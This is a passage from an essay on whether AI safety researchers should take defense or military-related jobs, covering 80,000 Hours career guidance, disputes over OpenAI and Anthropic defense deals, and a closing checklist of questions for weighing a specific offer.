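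All of this work involves militaries. Fujimoto and Benz want military strategists to take part, and only militaries have the systems that inspectors would need to examine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that researchers who want to shape policy "must engage with military actors," and one of the coauthors, Paul Lushenko, works at the US Army War College. But a meeting about test standards involves a researcher far less than a job on a drone program does, and many people who refuse weapons work could accept it. They can still expect some overlap with weapons work, because a test that proves to a rival that a drone stays within its limits also proves to the drone's own commanders that they can rely on it.

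### What career advisers recommend

Many people who want to reduce risks from AI consult 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) lists the Pentagon's AI office, DARPA and the NSA among the places that may influence AI policy. It argues that the government will probably help shape advanced AI and has few people who understand the risks. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they more often did good by stopping harmful policies than by starting helpful ones.

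The same guide advises against joining the military as a way into AI policy, because recruits would spend years on unrelated work. It also warns that some kinds of government involvement could worsen a race in which everyone neglects safety.

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, from November 2025, named Commerce and Defense as "especially promising" departments and called a security clearance a highly valuable credential. The group's *AI policy in the US government*, a review written ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, is less positive. It still lists Defense as relevant to AI policy but warns of "significant potential for harm" and says "we haven't recommended many DoD roles."

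The review doesn't explain the warning or mention the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so it doesn't show that the dispute prompted the warning. 80,000 Hours also kept Defense among the promising options when it updated its 2025 guide with a law from January 2026. On its job board, it gives the Pentagon's AI office as an example of a place to work. The advice is mixed, and there is no clear evidence that the contract disputes changed it.

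80,000 Hours did make one clear change in 2026, for a different reason. In July, it announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It said rapid AI progress had made work on AI much more valuable by comparison. This could steer more experienced people toward AI jobs, including some that involve defense.

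The general warnings in the government review apply closely to military work. A newcomer might tie AI safety to one political camp, or give the false impression that someone is managing the risks, which is the legitimization worry. The review also recommends congressional staff jobs, including on the Armed Services Committees, which oversee military AI. Since the Pentagon's own AI rules proved easy to reverse, helping to write a law may have a more lasting effect than working inside the department.

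Defense experience is also valuable outside government. The safety evaluator Apollo Research has advertised for a US/National Security Specialist with at least three years in US intelligence or defense and a prior clearance. As another route, 80,000 Hours recommends the fellowships run by Horizon and TechCongress, and it refers readers to a Horizon website that explains how clearances work. Fellowships can be very competitive, and the Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowships.

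### Disputes over the advice

The sharpest criticism concerns AI companies. The day after OpenAI announced its classified agreement, *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (Nick, 2026) called on 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI positions from its job board. Someone replied by quoting 80,000 Hours' 2015 list of the most harmful jobs, which ranked weapons research sixth because new weapons spread to both sides and usually make wars more destructive.

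Another commenter defended safety jobs at OpenAI, arguing that the company might build an AI system far more powerful than any person, so it needs a good safety team whether or not anyone trusts its leaders. A critic answered that if this is the real argument, career advisers should state it openly and warn applicants how hard it is to work for a company whose aims they reject. That seems fair, since applicants need this information to judge whether to take the job.

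80,000 Hours' main advice on such jobs, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), had its last major update in August 2024, before most of the military deals. It recommends judging the role as well as the company. Safety and security jobs may reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall, while most other jobs mainly help the company succeed. The article discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, which is relevant to its comparisons of companies.

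The article also rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. An employer usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so that person will probably advance a harmful project more than a replacement would. The same reasoning supports engagement when the work is beneficial. It doesn't show how large the difference is, though, and the article gives replaceability little weight because it is so hard to model.

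80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* considers taking a harmful job to be in a position to do good, such as joining a laboratory that develops dangerous biotechnology in order to blow the whistle if necessary. MacAskill (2017), a co-founder of the organization, concluded that taking directly harmful work is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. But people on both sides of the military debate could accept this rule, because they disagree about whether work such as testing a drone is harmful at all.

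*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* suggests using the law as a rule of thumb for judging whether a job is harmful. One commenter found this more permissive than 80,000 Hours' advice. The rule would be little help here, because the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about lawful uses of AI.

### Questions about a particular offer

A researcher with an offer from a defense institution, or from a company that supplies one, could ask:

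- What does the system do to people when it works? Safety work reduces only the harm from failures.
- Does the military already use it? If a safety review is keeping the system out of service, fixing its faults may be what lets it in.
- Who would take this job otherwise, and who would do the work the researcher gives up? Both replacements count.
- Who has to act on a bad test result? Finding two more faults achieves nothing if officials can ignore the report.
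- Are other people with the same skills considering refusal? A joint refusal can win terms that one person can't.
- What can the researcher publish, and what can they say after leaving? A resignation like Joseph Rotblat's, with the reasons kept secret, influences nobody.
- Could the researcher afford to quit? Savings, and friends outside the institution, make it easier to resist capture.
- Which of the promised safeguards could a new defense secretary cancel? The Pentagon adopted its AI principles in 2020, and its leaders were ignoring them by 2026.
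- What would make the researcher leave? It is best to write this down and show it to someone before starting, because a line is easier to move once a salary depends on it.
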